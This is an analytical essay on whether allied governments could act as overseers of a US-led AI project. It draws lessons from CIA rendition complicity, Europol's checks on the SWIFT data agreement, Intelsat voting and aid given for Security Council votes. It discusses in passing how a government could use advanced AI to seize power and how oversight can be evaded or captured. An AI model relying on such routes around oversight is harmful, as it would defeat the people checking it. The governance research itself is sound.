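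British intelligence officers worked alongside the Americans and relied on them for information about terrorist plots, although Britain did not host a CIA prison. In *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated anyone. But it found 13 occasions on which they saw detainees being mistreated, and 232 on which they kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment. In 28 cases they suggested, planned or agreed to renditions (secret transfers of prisoners between countries without a court's approval).

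Senior officials in London knew of the problem early. In January 2002, after an officer in Afghanistan reported how American soldiers were treating a prisoner, headquarters replied that the law did not require British staff to intervene, since the prisoner was not in British custody. The committee thought the British had seen themselves as the junior partner and had been uncomfortable complaining to their hosts, an explanation that does not depend on any American threat.

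### Who exposed the prisons, and how long it took

Most of what became public came from journalists and outside investigators. In November 2005, Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA had prisons in Eastern Europe, though the newspaper left out the countries' names at the request of American officials. According to the Senate summary, one host then demanded that its site close within days of the article. The details match Romania, which had hosted the prison for two years.

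Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, investigated CIA flights and secret prisons in Europe for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. He could not compel testimony, and worked from flight records and confidential interviews with intelligence officers. His first report, in 2006, described a "spider's web" of flights and named 14 European governments that had colluded. The second, in 2007, concluded that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons, which both governments denied, and named the presidents and security officials who knew. Marty argued that the CIA had worked under cover of the broad permissions for flights and bases that NATO members granted in October 2001.

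The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council's member states, took longer. It ruled against North Macedonia in 2012, nearly nine years after el-Masri's capture, against Poland in 2014, more than eleven years after the prison opened, and against Italy in 2016, thirteen years after the abduction in Milan. In 2018 it ruled against Romania and Lithuania, more than fourteen and thirteen years, respectively, after the CIA prisons there opened. In the Polish case, the judges thought it unlikely that local officials had watched the interrogations, but held that Poland knew what the CIA was using its territory for and should have prevented the abuse. Britain's parliamentary committee reported in 2018, sixteen years after the officer's message from Afghanistan, and had to stop its inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted.

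Punishment was even rarer. Prosecutors in Milan used mobile phone records to identify the kidnappers, and Italian courts eventually convicted 26 Americans in their absence. Successive Italian governments declined to pursue nearly all the extraditions and invoked state secrecy to shield their own intelligence service. Italy's highest court quashed the conviction of the former intelligence chief in 2014. The courts and investigators did act as checks, but they worked too slowly to be of use against someone seizing power with advanced AI.

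### Was dependence the reason?

The governments may have helped because they agreed with the United States. NATO had declared the September 11 attacks an attack on every member, and most European leaders wanted to prevent another. Dependence on American protection was clearly not necessary for a government to help. Sweden was outside NATO, yet in December 2001 it handed two Egyptian asylum seekers to American agents at a Stockholm airport. The Open Society Justice Initiative, in *Globalizing Torture* (2013), counted 54 governments that took part in some way, including Syria and Iran, which had no American protection to lose.

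Agreement about terrorism only partly explains why governments accepted the prisons. A government that thought they were justified would have had less reason to ask for a memorandum about prisoners' treatment, as Poland did, or to turn prisoners away and then relent. Iliescu gave NATO membership as his reason. But Romania joined NATO in March 2004 and kept the prison for another twenty months, so wanting to join cannot have been the only motive. By then Romania may have kept the prison out of habit, to stay in American favour, or because nobody had found out.

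The cases suggest that dependence on American protection made it easier for leaders to agree to American requests and harder for officials to ask what those requests involved. Secrecy then prevented much of the remaining scrutiny, as it had when Churchill kept Britain's atomic veto to himself. In Lithuania, even a president's refusal did not settle the matter, because the people who dealt with the Americans every day worked for an intelligence service that had its own relationship with the CIA.

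### How gently do allies criticise each other?

Secret prisons are an extreme case, and investigators studied them because something had gone wrong. Terman and Voeten examined a much larger and more ordinary body of evidence, the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review. Each member state presents its human rights record in turn, and any other state may make recommendations, which the state under review must publicly accept or decline. The study covers 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions, which began in 2008.

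Terman and Voeten scored each recommendation from 1, for praise or a request for minimal change, to 3, for a demand that the state change its behaviour. States accepted 96 percent of the mildest recommendations and 56 percent of the most severe. The researchers then compared reviewers with different ties to the state under review, allowing for the difference in the two countries' human rights records and for each country's fixed characteristics, such as a general tendency to be harsh.

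States were slightly gentler towards their friends. When two states' voting records at the United Nations were closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between pairs of states), the average severity fell by 0.13 points. A formal military alliance lowered it by only 0.04 points, or 0.06 if the analysis leaves out voting records. States that bought weapons from the country under review were 0.08 to 0.09 points gentler, while sellers were not measurably gentler towards their buyers. The comparison between buyers and sellers comes closest to isolating dependence, because two states that vote alike may just agree. The result is what Snyder would expect, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak.

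Allies were also more likely than other states to take part in a review, and on 1,454 occasions a military ally made a recommendation of the most severe kind. But criticizing a government in a Geneva meeting room carries little risk, and some governments still would not do it. In Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate the dictatorship, and Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy.

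More encouragingly, when friends do criticise, states are more likely to listen. For each standard deviation of closeness in voting with the country making a recommendation, a state was 6 percentage points more likely to accept it, or 8 points if the recommendation was severe. Terman and Voeten argue that governments dismiss attacks from rivals as propaganda but take a friend's complaint as a sign that the relationship is at risk. States were also 5 to 6 points more likely to accept recommendations from a country that sold them weapons.

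This helps an allied overseer of the United States only in part. The arms result concerns suppliers that criticise their customers, but in the AI project customers would be scrutinising their supplier. Terman and Voeten expected only the stronger partner to influence the weaker, and did not test whether a customer's criticism influences its supplier. The voting result is more relevant, since most of the proposed partners vote fairly similarly to the United States. States also often fail to carry out recommendations they accept. The monitoring group UPR Info found that about two and a half years later, states had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19 percent of the others.

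### Drug boats, Caracas and Iran

American allies have had several chances to object in the past fifteen months. In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The Justice Department argues in a secret memorandum that the country is in an armed conflict with certain criminal groups. *On Notice* (Basmaci and Chappell, 2026) reports that legal experts have almost universally rejected the official justification, and it calls the strikes extrajudicial killings. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), an investigation for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, counted 63 attacks and 221 deaths by mid-July 2026. The strikes have continued since then, including one that killed six people on 30 November, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder,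 2026).

Three of the eight proposed AI partners limited their help. Unnamed sources told CNN that Britain stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected boats in October 2025 because its officials thought the strikes were unlawful. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false but, Just Security noted, did not explain why. The heads of the Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared, and the Dutch defence minister barred the operation from facilities on Aruba and Curaçao. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes.

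None of the three made a forceful public protest. France, which has no place in the proposed project, objected more openly, with its foreign minister saying that the operations disregarded international law. In December 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) urged all four governments to object publicly, arguing that the rules depend on countries speaking up even when a powerful friend breaks them. Britain's withdrawal was also incomplete. Defence ministry records show that British personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes (Overton, 2026, *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*), though this does not mean that they took part.

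Legal risk helps explain why these governments withheld help but said little. Under international law, a state that knowingly gives significant help to another state's unlawful act can share responsibility for it. Basmaci and Chappell argue that intelligence and bases easily count as help, and that the strikes are too public for anyone to claim ignorance. An ally that withholds its intelligence protects its own officials from this risk without having to persuade Washington of anything, but the boats' crews may be no safer.

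American officials said that losing British information would not seriously hurt their operations, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Colombia had far more leverage, because it had supplied about 85 percent of the usable intelligence at the American task force that coordinates drug interdiction. Its president, Gustavo Petro, called the boat strikes murder and suspended intelligence sharing in November 2025. A day later he allowed sharing again where it seemed unlikely to contribute to abuses, and his criticism softened after a friendly meeting with Trump in February.

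Most of the proposed partners were even quieter when American troops captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) found no justification for the raid in international law. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, declined to say whether it was lawful, according to bne IntelliNews' *World leaders divided over US capture of Venezuela's Maduro*, and the German chancellor called the question "complex". Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Offer Muted Response After Trump's Venezuela Raid* (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea and Australia avoided condemning the raid. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China, U.S. Allies in Asia Respond to Maduro Capture* attributes their caution, and Canada's, partly to trade and security, and says the allies probably feared tariffs "or worse". But few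 of them were sorry to see Maduro go, and Starmer said that Britain would "shed no tears", so their statements don't show how much of the restraint came from fear.

The war with Iran tested the allies harder, because the United States needed their bases. Britain refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the opening US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Starmer agreed that the Americans could use British bases for a "limited defensive purpose", which was to hit Iranian missile sites. He then told Parliament, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), that staying out of the opening strikes had been a deliberate decision. Trump complained that Starmer had taken "far too long", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's Iran war widens, forcing reluctant allies to choose*.

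Drone Wars (2026), a British campaign group, writes that the policy changed "under significant pressure". Iran had also begun to fire at Gulf states that Britain regards as allies, and the government based its legal case on defending them. Both could have contributed to the change. The limit was hard to enforce. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that American pilots would have to attack missiles that threatened the Gulf states while sparing those that threatened their own forces. Conditional consent to the use of an AI system would also be hard to enforce if the overseer could not see what the system was doing.

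Spain went furthest, refusing the use of two jointly run bases, citing the United Nations Charter, and later closing its airspace to aircraft involved in the attacks. But a single refusal achieves little when another ally will provide the same thing. At least seven of the American aircraft that left Spain landed at Ramstein in Germany, according to Militarnyi's *Spain Refuses to Provide USA with Air Bases for Strikes on Iran* (2026). Italy turned away bombers bound for Sicily because Washington had not asked for clearance, but its defence minister then denied any rift, as Arab News' *Europe pushes back on some US military operations* reported. Hvylya, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, concluded that European dissent had done little to constrain the operation.

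Neither Spain nor Italy would be a founding member of the AI project. Of the countries that would be, Australia and Canada backed the strikes on Iran, according to All Israel News' *Western nations largely express ‘concern’ but offer only lukewarm support* (2026), and South Korea urged all parties to reduce tensions. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Wary of wider conflict, European allies stress they didn’t join Iran strikes* (2026) thought Britain had avoided criticising Washington because it also wanted the Iranian regime to end. Al Majalla's *Will European allies get drawn into the US-Iran war?* (2026) instead describes allies that changed their position after Trump verbally attacked them.

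### How much the eight partners depend on the United States

All eight partners rely on the United States for some of their security, but to very different degrees. The troop numbers below are approximate and date from early 2025.

| Partner | American promise of defence | Main forms of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | 28,500 American troops; an American general would command the combined forces in a war; no nuclear weapons of its own |
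| Japan | Treaty of 1960 | 55,000 American troops; no nuclear weapons of its own |
| Germany | NATO | 35,000 American troops; American nuclear bombs on its soil |
| Netherlands | NATO | American fighter aircraft and nuclear protection |
| Canada | NATO | Shared air defence of North America |
| Britain | NATO | Its own nuclear warheads, on missiles from a stock shared with the United States |
| Australia | Treaty of 1951 | Advanced weapons, munitions and intelligence; planned nuclear-powered submarines |
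| New Zealand | Suspended by Washington in 1986 | Shared intelligence |

South Korea and Japan would lose the most without American protection, because both have nuclear-armed neighbours and no other ally that could replace the United States. Germany and the Netherlands also need American help against Russia, but they have many other allies, including Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons. Canada could not easily replace American protection, but its location gives the United States its own reasons to protect Canadian airspace.

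Australia faces less immediate danger but has tied itself closely to American equipment. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) argues that the agreement to acquire nuclear-powered submarines deepens this dependence and gives Washington another way to press for concessions. New Zealand depends least on the United States. It lost its American guarantee after it barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons, but it remained in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

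The recent record fits this ranking only loosely. Japan and South Korea were among the most cautious, and the three partners that withheld intelligence over the boat strikes all have more alternatives or more secure surroundings. But those three also had something to withhold because they had ships, territories or intelligence in the region, and Japan and South Korea did not. Australia endorsed the attack on Iran even though it has no hostile neighbour. Eight countries and a few episodes are not enough to separate the effect of dependence from those of geography, party politics and sincere agreement.

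The AI project would also require these governments to do more than they have done so far. Under MacAskill's rule, a major decision needs the support of six of the nine founding members, so blocking one by vote takes four. If Britain, Canada and the Netherlands objected, they would still need a fourth from among New Zealand, Australia, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea would need American forces most in a crisis over Taiwan or Korea, which is also when a president might have the best excuse for demanding emergency powers over the AI.

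## Can overseers who share the gains still say no?

Partners in an AI project would profit from the work they were supposed to check, so they could lose dividends and AI services if they stopped it. The European Union has been in a similar position since 2010. Its police agency, Europol, has to approve American requests for records of European bank transfers, and it receives many of the leads on suspected terrorists that American analysts find in those records.

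### Why the European Parliament wanted a check

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data. It did not need European permission, because SWIFT kept a full copy of its messages on a server in the United States. On 1 January 2010 SWIFT reorganised its system and stopped copying European messages to the United States. The US then needed an agreement with the EU to keep the programme going.

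The European Parliament had to consent, and in February 2010 it refused. Its members objected that the Treasury would receive records in bulk, mostly about people not suspected of anything, and they wanted a European authority to examine each request. The negotiators revised the text to give this task to Europol, and Parliament approved it on 8 July. Parliament was in a strong position because the Americans had just lost their own copy of the data and its members received no leads that a refusal would cut off.

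Europol was an odd choice for the job. The European Citizen (2012), a blog on EU politics, pointed out that the agency could gain from the leads and was "not exactly the impartial check of a judicial body". EU officials saw its police work as a qualification. The European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012) argued that only people who understand operations and security needs can judge whether a request is too broad.

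### How Europol checks a request

Article 4 of the agreement sets out the procedure. About once a month, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request that lists countries, types of payment message and a period, usually four weeks. Europol gets a copy at the same time, along with a file of reasons that SWIFT does not see. Europol must decide whether the request identifies the data clearly, shows that the data are needed to fight terrorism, and is as narrow as possible. The request must also leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. Europol (2011) told Parliament that a unit of three counter-terrorism specialists assesses the request, the agency's lawyers and data protection officer give advice, and a senior official decides. If Europol approves, SWIFT must send the data directly to the Treasury.

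Europol never sees this data and cannot tell how much of it there is. The requests do not name the people the Americans want to investigate, because the Treasury has to show a link to terrorism only when an analyst later searches the records. Europol therefore judges whether, for example, a month of one type of message from one country is likely to be useful. A police officer can form a sensible view on this, but an outsider would struggle to show that the officer was wrong.

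The gains come through two other articles. Under Article 9 the Treasury passes on what it finds about threats in Europe, and under Article 10 European authorities can ask it to search the data for them. They made 15 such requests in the first six months, or about 2.5 a month, and 508 in the three years to November 2021, or about 14 a month. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), almost half of the leads from all the programme's searches now go to Europol. As well as checking the programme, Europol uses it in every terrorist incident it works on and has run campaigns to persuade national police forces to use it.

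### The first inspections

The Joint Supervisory Body, a panel of officials from national data protection authorities, inspected Europol. It had full access to the agency's files and no use for the leads. Its inspectors visited in November 2010 and examined the first four American requests, all of which Europol had approved. Their March 2011 report was harsh, according to *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*, by the digital rights network EDRi. They found the requests too abstract for anyone to verify whether they were as narrow as possible. Treasury officials had also influenced Europol's decisions by briefing its staff orally, but without a record of the briefings, the inspectors could not judge whether they made up for what the written requests lacked. Alexander Alvaro, who was responsible for the agreement in Parliament, said that members felt "betrayed".

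Europol replied that the agreement covers bulk data and so allows some abstraction. By April 2011 it had received eight requests and approved them all. But it had asked for more written information on five of them and missed its 48-hour deadline on six, once taking 16 days. These delays suggest that it was not simply approving whatever it received. Europol was also right that the agreement covers bulk data, since Parliament had accepted bulk transfers when it approved the revised text.

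The requests then improved. The Treasury's file of reasons grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, and the Treasury added much of the new material in response to Europol's questions or the inspectors' advice. In the 20 months to September 2012, Europol received 21 requests, asked for more information on three and rejected none. Its data protection officer confirmed that it had never approved a request against his advice.

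The EU team that reviewed the agreement with the Treasury in 2012 was satisfied. It also wrote that neither it nor any other monitoring body should substitute its own "less informed judgement" for Europol's decision on whether a request was narrow enough. This left Europol with the final decision on the criterion that had worried Parliament most.

### The report that the Ombudsman could not read

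The Joint Supervisory Body finished a second inspection report in March 2012 and published only a summary. A member of Parliament asked Europol for the full text. Europol refused, and in June 2013 the member complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman has a legal right to inspect documents in confidence, so Emily O'Reilly, who took up the post that October, asked to read the report to judge whether Europol had good grounds for keeping it secret. Europol agreed and arranged security for the visit.

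The Treasury then refused permission under the "technical modalities", a document the European Commission had negotiated with the Americans to settle the practical details of Europol's checks. One clause forbids Europol to share any information from the Treasury without the Treasury's written consent. According to the European Ombudsman's decision closing the case in September 2014, the Americans complained that the inspectors had written a classified report without American knowledge or consent and then circulated a summary. O'Reilly appealed to the American ambassador, without success.

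O'Reilly (2015), in *Presentation by the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly*, told Parliament that no one had previously denied the office this right of inspection in its twenty-year history. An EU body had written the report, which concerned an EU agency. Officials had signed the technical modalities nearly three weeks after Parliament consented to the agreement and three days before it took effect. Neither Parliament nor the member states' governments had approved the modalities. The Commission answered that security cooperation rests on a basic rule that secret information can be passed on only with the originator's consent. O'Reilly accepted the rule but said that inspecting a document confidentially differed from passing information on.

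Europol did its utmost to persuade the Treasury, so nobody had captured it here. The Americans could withhold the report because the Commission had given them that power in a document few people had read. A treaty for an AI project would need many such documents, on matters like access to data centres and the handling of model weights, and officials would probably write them after the legislatures had voted. A rule that no partner may share American information without American consent would look routine in any of them.

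### Later inspections

The Europol Joint Supervisory Body's *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement* (2015) found that Europol's procedures were sufficient and that the improvements seen in 2012 had lasted, but that some of the reasons given in the requests were out of date. The inspectors repeated that a "massive, regular" transfer of data was continuing, and that narrow requests were hard to reconcile with a programme of this kind. An earlier follow-up report, which Statewatch quotes, called this a political question for legislators that better paperwork could not resolve.

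The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator, later took over the inspections. After a two-day visit in February 2019, the EDPS (2019) concluded that Europol "manages well" its checks, paying close attention to detail and using its own intelligence to test what the Americans told it. But the EDPS also found gaps. The Treasury relies on a yearly analysis of which countries and message types have proved useful to justify its requests. Europol did not have this analysis and took the Treasury's word for it. The requests were also long and changed little from month to month, and because the Treasury did not mark the changes, Europol could easily miss something new.

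The inspectors also noticed that nobody checked whether SWIFT and Europol received the same request. If the Treasury had sent Europol a narrower version, by mistake or on purpose, Europol would have approved one request while SWIFT carried out another. There is no sign that this happened. An AI project would face the same problem whenever its partners approved a model or a set of instructions, because the partners would need proof that the system in use was the one they had examined.

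### Overseers inside the Treasury

A second check takes place in Washington after the data arrives, by overseers whom SWIFT and the EU each appoint to work inside the Treasury. They can watch searches as analysts make them, demand an explanation of the link to terrorism, and block any search that breaks the rules. The permanent EU overseer started in May 2011, after the Treasury agreed to the appointment, and a deputy joined in 2012. That year, American security rules still kept the EU overseer from seeing some of the data, so SWIFT's overseers had to cover those cases.

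Between December 2018 and November 2021, Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, or about 40 each working day. The overseers checked every one within a working day, questioned 697 (about one in 43) and blocked 114 (about one in 261). These are the latest published figures, and they cover SWIFT's overseers as well as the EU's. The EU's reviewers examined 20 searches they had chosen at random and found no violations.

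These overseers do refuse searches, and they can do so before the Treasury passes any results on. But they have not had to stop something that senior American officials badly wanted. They blocked the 114 searches because the search terms were too broad, and the Treasury itself says that broad searches are a nuisance because they return too much irrelevant material. An analyst whose search is blocked can narrow the terms and try again.

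The overseers also see only the searches that pass through this system. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency had been tapping SWIFT directly. Parliament voted that October to ask for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission accepted American assurances and kept it in force. In the 2022 review, the Treasury again said that no American agency had collected SWIFT's European messages outside the agreement, a claim that neither Europol nor the overseers in Washington could have checked.

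### Was Europol captured?

Europol's early failures look more like weakness than capture. It had two days to judge vague requests for data it could not see. When the inspectors complained, it asked for more detail and got it. A captured agency would have had little reason to ask. The leads are also unlikely to explain its approvals, since Europol approved every request from 2010 to 2012, when it was getting little in return. It received only eight unsolicited leads from the Treasury in 2013, but 904 in 2014 and 1,202 in roughly the first four months of 2015.

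The later period is harder to judge. From December 2018 to November 2021, Europol handled 33 requests and never had to ask for further information. The Commission says this was because the Treasury's files had become so thorough. But during those three years, EDPS inspectors, who had no stake in the leads, took only two days to identify an important analysis that Europol lacked and should request. Auditors are supposed to find gaps, though, and anyone who reads a similar file every month for eight years will start to skim. The leads may have made Europol less curious, but boredom would explain the lack of questions just as well.

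Europol probably approved most of the requests because it agreed with them. Its specialists spend their careers pursuing terrorists and would have thought most of the requests reasonable even if the Treasury had given them nothing. The EU chose an overseer that already shared the Treasury's aims, so there was less need to capture it. The same could happen in an AI project if the partners let their defence ministries or intelligence services cast the votes.

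Overall, this check improved. It made the Americans write down their reasons and drop some searches. It is unknown whether Europol would refuse an entire request and risk losing the leads that European police now rely on. Only Parliament has refused everything, and it did so before the new agreement existed.

### How Intelsat's members got better terms

The bank-data agreement gives Europe information. The AI proposal would also give the partners equity, an arrangement modelled on Intelsat. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded that satellite consortium in 1964 under interim agreements. Most of what follows comes from Forethought, which favours the Intelsat model.

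The founders set their voting shares by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and under the rules for admitting new members its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

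Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But for budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe. Together they held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then outvote the Europeans. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, which could mean either that the Americans took account of objections beforehand or that the others saw no point in voting against them.

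In return for their money, members received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

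But the Europeans did secure a promise that everyone would negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members could set up separate regional systems through an agreed procedure.

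Intelsat shows that minority owners can stand up to the United States while taking its money. But it helped that the interim agreements obliged Washington to hold the talks, that the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and that everybody expected the American lead in technology to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that with AI the lead might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up control later. Intelsat's timetable would also be far too slow for an AI project, because most of the danger could come in the first few years. Intelsat's members waited nine years for better voting terms and fifteen for COMSAT to stop managing the system.

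The members were also fighting for their own benefit, because they wanted a bigger say in a business they partly owned. The AI proposal may require its partners to give up some of their profits to protect Americans from their own government, and nobody asked the members to do that.

### What a stake of 1.9 percent would be worth

If the eight allies in MacAskill's plan split their 15 percent of the equity equally, each would own 1.875 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the project is worth $10 trillion and pays out $500 billion a year. Each ally's stake would be worth $187.5 billion and pay about $9.4 billion a year.

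That would matter far more to some countries than to others. New Zealand's economy produces roughly $260 billion a year, so the stake would be worth more than eight months of its national income. The annual dividend would be about 3.6 percent of GDP, or nearly $1,800 per New Zealander. For Germany, whose economy is almost twenty times larger, the same dividend would be about 0.2 percent of GDP, or about $110 per person. New Zealand relies least on American protection, so it might otherwise be the freest to object, but equal shares would give it the most to lose relative to its economy.

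The founders could avoid this by dividing the 15 percent in proportion to GDP. Each of the eight would then receive a dividend worth just under 0.4 percent of its GDP. New Zealand's equity share and weighted vote would both fall to about 0.2 percent, though it would still count as one of the nine founding members.

### Would owners protect anyone but themselves?

A minority shareholder has good reason to want honest accounts, independent courts and limits on what the majority can do. An American president who seized power unlawfully could also cancel foreign shares, and no court would be left to stop it. Owners would also have a reason to check how the project uses its computers. If officials secretly diverted 5 percent of the computing power to spying on the opposition, and profits fell by the same proportion, the project would lose $25 billion a year and each ally about $470 million. Finance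 ministries would want to know where the money had gone, and their auditors might find the misuse before any intelligence service did.

But misuse inside the United States may not cost the other owners anything. If the White House paid the full commercial price for the computing power it used against its opponents, their dividends would rise. A president who had seized power would still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, and would be foolish to rob the countries that supply them. Continuing to pay the partners would be the cheapest way to keep them quiet.

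A simple calculation shows when equity would help. Suppose that refusing an American request would cost the project 5 percent of its value through delays or American retaliation, and that if the misuse succeeds, the new regime might later confiscate the partners' shares. If a refusal is certain to prevent the misuse, a partner that cares only about its investment should refuse when the chance of confiscation is above 5 percent. If a refusal has only a one in four chance of working, the chance of confiscation has to be above about 17 percent.

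The size of the stake does not affect this result, because a larger stake increases the loss from refusing and the loss from confiscation in the same proportion. Giving the partners more equity would therefore make them care more about the decision without making them more likely to refuse. It could even make them less likely to refuse, because a government that would have refused on principle would have more money to lose by doing so. Politicians would also tend to give more weight to the loss from refusing, which would appear in the next budget, than to a confiscation that might never come.

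The AI services could influence partners more than the dividends do. Europol receives no money from the bank-data programme, but its officers use the leads in their daily work. In an AI project, a partner's hospitals, tax offices and armed forces might come to depend on the project's models, so a vote to stop a release or shut down a data centre could disrupt those services within hours. The officials advising on the vote might use the models themselves.

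A treaty could reduce both losses by guaranteeing that, during any halt, the partners would keep the models they already had and go on receiving dividends at the previous year's rate. On the figures above, a year of dividends for all eight allies would cost $75 billion. The project would need to set this money aside in advance, outside American control, because a government determined to misuse the AI would not pay its partners for stopping it.

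## Can consent be bought or forced, and who refuses?

Guaranteed dividends would not protect the partners from pressure outside the project. Washington could reward an ally's vote with a side payment, which is a benefit outside the matter being decided, such as money, trade or weapons. It could also take these benefits away after a refusal. Marshall Plan aid came close to being a side payment when Britain gave up its atomic veto. The United States has sought other countries' votes most regularly at the United Nations Security Council, so researchers have been able to check whether money follows those votes.

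### Aid for members of the Security Council

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five permanent members, including the United States, each hold a veto. Ten other countries are elected to two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto, so the United States needs the votes of at least four elected members to pass one.

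Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) compares the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001. After adjusting for worldwide changes in aid, regional trends and lasting differences between countries, aid was 59 percent higher during a term. The average country in the sample received about $26 million a year in 1996 dollars, so an increase of that size would be worth about $16 million. The estimate is imprecise, and one this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if a seat made no difference.

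The differences between years are more convincing than the average. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years. In the most newsworthy years, their aid rose by nearly 170 percent, or by about 110 percent after allowing for national income. Governments campaign for seats years in advance and cannot know whether a crisis will come during their term. Diplomatic skill might help a country win both a seat and more aid, but it would not explain why aid rises most in newsworthy years.

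The timing also suggests that the seat brought the extra aid. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to the Council, rose in the election year, stayed up during the term and fell back soon afterwards. If sitting on the Council had only drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should have lasted longer. Development aid from the United Nations itself rose by 53 percent in important years, mostly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

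Kuziemko and Werker did not examine how the members voted. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected the votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, including failed proposals. They compared three groups of aid-eligible countries from 1960 onwards: members that voted with the United States every time in a given year, members that disagreed at least once, and countries not on the Council. They also looked at loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has the most votes.

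Members that always voted with the United States received about 42 percent more American aid than they otherwise would have, and about 51 percent more in loans from each of the two lenders. Members that disagreed even once saw no clear increase in aid or loans, but the difference between the two groups in World Bank loans could be due to chance.

Countries friendly to the United States received more American aid, while less friendly ones received more from the IMF and the World Bank. Dreher and colleagues argue that American presidents use the international lenders to reward governments that Congress or voters would not want to help openly. Ecuador, for example, had a president critical of the United States when it served on the UN Security Council in 1991 and 1992. It voted for the American position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. Its American aid fell, but its World Bank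 loans rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, and were $173 million in 1991.

Loyal members got no more than usual from the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, or from a European development bank in which it has less influence. This makes it less likely that they had become more attractive to lenders in general. It also means that an auditor looking for payments to members of an AI project might find nothing in the American budget.

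### Did the money change any votes?

A seat on the Council probably increases aid, at least in important years, but neither study can settle whether aid causes governments to vote differently. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden causes, especially of how countries vote. A new government that wants better relations with Washington may vote with it more often and also receive more money, without anyone trading one for the other. The result held when the researchers accounted for how closely each country had voted with the United States in the General Assembly the year before, but that would not capture a government's change of course since then.

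Some of the money may also have gone to governments that would have voted the same way without it. A president might pay them to keep their goodwill or to help them with opponents at home. These payments would look the same in the data as payments that changed a vote, but only the latter would be evidence of capture.

The results may also not apply to Germany or Japan, since both studies concentrate on countries poor enough to receive aid. Kuziemko and Werker got similar results when they added high-income countries, but we learn little about rich countries from this because they receive hardly any aid. An extra $16 million can matter a great deal to a poor government but is too little to interest the German government. Rich allies want other things, such as access to the American market, advanced chips and protection, and they have more to lose if Washington withdraws them.

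The Council evidence suggests that a president may pay for votes that are not needed to win. Dreher and colleagues cite research finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. An American government might likewise want all eight allies to approve a controversial use of AI to reassure Congress and the public. A lone dissenter could then be useful even without the power to block anything, because its refusal would weaken that reassurance, and the government would have a reason to pressure it.

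### Yemen's vote in 1990

On 29 November 1990 the Council authorised the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Twelve members voted in favour, Yemen and Cuba voted against, and China abstained. China could have vetoed the resolution, so its abstention was valuable. According to Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress whom Dreher and colleagues quote, the American government unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote.

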